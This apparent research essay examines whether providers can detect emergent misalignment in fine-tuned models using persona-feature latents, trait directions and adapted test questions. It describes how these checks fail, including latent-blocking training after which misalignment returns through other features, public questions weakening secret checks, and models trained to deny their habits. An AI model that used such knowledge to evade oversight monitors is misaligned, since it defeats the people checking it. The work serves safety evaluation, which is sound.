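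In the GPT-4o mixtures described earlier, by contrast, latent #10 rose on general questions when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code, although the misalignment score was 0%. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with 5% insecure code can be misaligned when the coding cue is present. The raised latent may therefore have been a correct warning about behaviour that the 44 questions did not bring out.

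However, the good examples in those GPT-4o mixtures were also code. The prompts gave the model no obvious way to tell when to write insecure code, so the change from fine-tuning was less likely to become tied to a cue. If good and bad examples look different, the latent's activation might rise less on general questions.

Dilution can also weaken other internal signs of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in a modest amount of unrelated text made the traces of a model's training subject much fainter, though in one model they never disappeared completely. Those traces reflect what the training data was about rather than a character, so this is only indirect evidence about persona features.

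Higher activation of misaligned-persona features on general questions is worth investigating, but finding no increase is weak evidence that a model is sound, especially if the customer's data contains several distinct kinds of example.

### Testing in the customer's own context

An outside auditor who doesn't know the training data would have to guess the cue, but a provider has the customer's upload and can build tests from it. The provider could ask the 44 questions with the customer's system message and format, or have a language model adapt them to the customer's subject, as when the road trip became a fishing trip.

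This differs from running the models on samples of the customer's data. A request for a fish recipe gives a model little opportunity to express views on power or crime, while a general question asked in a fishing context includes the cue and also gives the model an opportunity to misbehave.

The provider must run the original model on the adapted questions, as it must with the customer's own data. It also needs readings from harmless runs on similarly adapted questions.

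A large upload may contain many cues. Suppose a provider sorts the data into 20 groups and adapts all 44 questions to each group. At 300 tokens per question, running both models takes 20 × 44 × 300 × 2 = 528,000 tokens. That is about 29% of one pass through 6,000 training examples of 300 tokens each, compared with about 4% for the simpler check. A provider could reserve the larger check for uploads with clearly separate parts.

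Looking only at the largest groups would be risky. When the coding cue was present, misalignment increased on average with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

Even thorough testing would miss some cues. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gives it Hitler's persona, and inoculated it with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Afterwards, a system message with the opposite instruction also brought the persona back in some runs. With a message asking the model to be funny when role-playing, some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, though they differed only in their random seed.

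### Does all broad misalignment pass through these features?

In GPT-4o, latent #10 became more active after training on every set of wrong advice and insecure code that Wang and colleagues tried. But other kinds of training might cause misalignment that shows up mainly in other features.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues studied one such case in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers with no harmful content about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and over 60% of the time after training on the worst.

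The researchers attribute this to a conflict between what the model learns to say and what it still represents as true. To test this, they selected 12 facts from Wikipedia's current-events page and trained the model on a false version of each, using one dataset that asserted the falsehood and another that described a world in which it was true. The second dataset led the model to believe the falsehood more deeply and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on plain assertions, misalignment correlated closely with how strongly the activations still favoured the truth (r = 0.96 on Betley's questions).

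This could affect honest customers who update a model's knowledge. If a company teaches a model that a law has changed, the new fact contradicts what the model learned before, much as a falsehood would. The study tested only false facts, so it doesn't show whether true updates have the same effect.

A before-and-after comparison would probably detect some of these models if it covered the right traits. On 50 neutral questions, the models trained on wrong answers in the four fields moved mainly towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and moved further as the training answers got worse. The researchers used persona vectors, so it is unclear how far a counterpart of latent #10 would have risen, though wrong mathematics did raise #10 in GPT-4o. A provider that watches only for a villain persona could still get a weaker signal from these models, as it could from models that learn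 to cheat.

Running the training data through the original model cannot replace examining the tuned model. Persona vectors measured this way gave similar values for the two versions of the false facts, even though one version caused more misalignment.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposed in May 2026 a loss of distinct characters, which a rise in one latent might not capture. In the study, GPT-4o answered a moral-values questionnaire in 100 ordinary roles, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Before training, it chose the ends of the rating scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, but also to 48% after training on secure code. Its answers also became less consistent when it repeated a question in the same role.

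The study then looked inside Qwen3-235B, using activations for 1,000 roles. It measured how many directions effectively carry the differences between roles with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If three directions carry equal variation, PR is 3. If their variation is 4, 1 and 1, PR is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. Shifting every role equally towards a villain leaves PR unchanged.

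Training on insecure code lowered PR in the final layer by 10.5% from the original model, about seven percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. An autoencoder in a middle layer, like the one for GPT-4o, might therefore detect little of this change.

This doesn't show that a model can become misaligned without its persona features rising, because the study did not measure those features. According to the study, a shift towards a darker character and a loss of distinct characters can also occur together. The internal measurement comes from only one training run of each kind. A provider could record PR as an extra signal, but the questionnaire results suggest it would have to allow for large changes after harmless training.

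*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, because the model's internal representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is a reason to distrust overall change in representations as a warning, but it is weaker evidence against selected features, since latent #10 fell as GPT-4o recovered and the seven trait directions caught far more misaligned models than the size of the overall change did.

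### When the features become a training target

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested more directly whether misalignment can return through other features. Their latent-blocking experiments on Llama 3.1 8B used a penalty on 20 latents. For latents that rise in misaligned models, the training objective was

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ max(0, zᵢ(tuned) − zᵢ(original))²

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a latent rises from 0.05 to 0.15, it adds λ × 0.01 to the loss, and if it falls, it adds nothing. For latents that fall in misaligned models, the researchers reversed the subtraction.

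The penalty on the 20 latents prevented most misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned in longer runs. In one model trained on bad financial advice, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes, compared with 40% after one pass without the penalty. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the latents had not become active again on the training answers.

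Several further tests support the explanation that the model had found other features to use:

- The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, so there was no sign that the latents had lost their meaning.
- Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring.
- When they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's for each generated token, misalignment fell to zero.
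- A new search found other latents in the same layer that could cause or repair misalignment, with about 60% of the effect of the first set on average.

The layer still carried a signal of misalignment that the 20 chosen latents didn't capture. Penalising both the old and the new latents reduced misalignment further.

For a provider, the result has two limits. Ordinary customer training doesn't penalise these latents, so it puts no particular pressure on the model to avoid them. The researchers also tracked the penalty only on training answers, so the blocked latents might have risen on the test questions, where a provider would look.

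The experiment shows why a measure used in training loses value as a check. A low reading is reassuring only if misaligned models usually have high ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 200 tuned models is misaligned, and that 5% of misaligned models and 98% of sound ones pass the check. Then only about 1 in 3,900 models that pass is misaligned. If training instead keeps the latent low in every model, they all pass, and the check can't distinguish misaligned models from sound ones. Blocking may still make misalignment rarer, but the provider needs another way to find out whether it did.

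A provider that blocks some features should reserve others, along with private test questions, for the final check. The two sets will never be fully separate, because features overlap and suppressing one can affect another. Grading the model's answers gives further evidence that doesn't depend on the features. The provider should also avoid retraining a flagged model with new settings until it passes, because this gradually selects for low readings rather than for sound models.

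Repairs need similar caution. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tried to remove the persona subspace by editing the model's weights. Adding the persona direction to the edited model's activations still made misaligned answers more likely, at the same strength as in the unedited model. About 97% of the direction extracted from the edited model lay in the subspace the edit was supposed to remove. In a single test with an inoculation-style prompt, the edited model again shifted towards misaligned answers.

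Steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering, but they ran each condition only once. Nadaf got the opposite result by removing the subspace completely, so the method of intervention seems to matter a lot.

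### A customer who wants to pass

A hosted customer has no access to activations or latents, and the provider can also keep the test questions and threshold private. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider controls the training objective, so a customer can't add a penalty like the one used in the blocking experiments. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the grader, but it can score only answers, not activations.

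Keeping the test questions secret makes it hard for a customer to train directly against the check, or to know how close a model is to failing it. But secrecy doesn't help the provider catch misalignment that depends on a context it never tests.

Secrecy also protects the check less when parts of it are public. Wang and colleagues' 44 questions are available to other researchers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used them to find latents for Llama 3.1 8B and released those latents too. If the original model is open-weight, anyone can examine its activations. A provider would do better to write its own questions and choose its own latents. It could also tell customers only whether a model passed, since detailed readings would reveal more about the check.

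Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training data can pass a content filter and still make a model misaligned, so screening the upload is not enough by itself. OpenAI gave Dubiński and colleagues access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, so their results don't show how much OpenAI's normal screening would have stopped.

The main tests of persona features and trait directions don't measure how well the comparison would work against an adversary. Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues, and Nghiem and colleagues all trained models without trying to hide the misalignment from the check. The blocking experiments did suppress the features, but they did so to prevent misalignment, and they used access to activations that a hosted customer doesn't have.

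The AuditBench models come closer to deliberate concealment, but they learned to deny their habits in conversation, not to keep the activations of particular latents low. We therefore can't use the results on them as a miss rate for this comparison.
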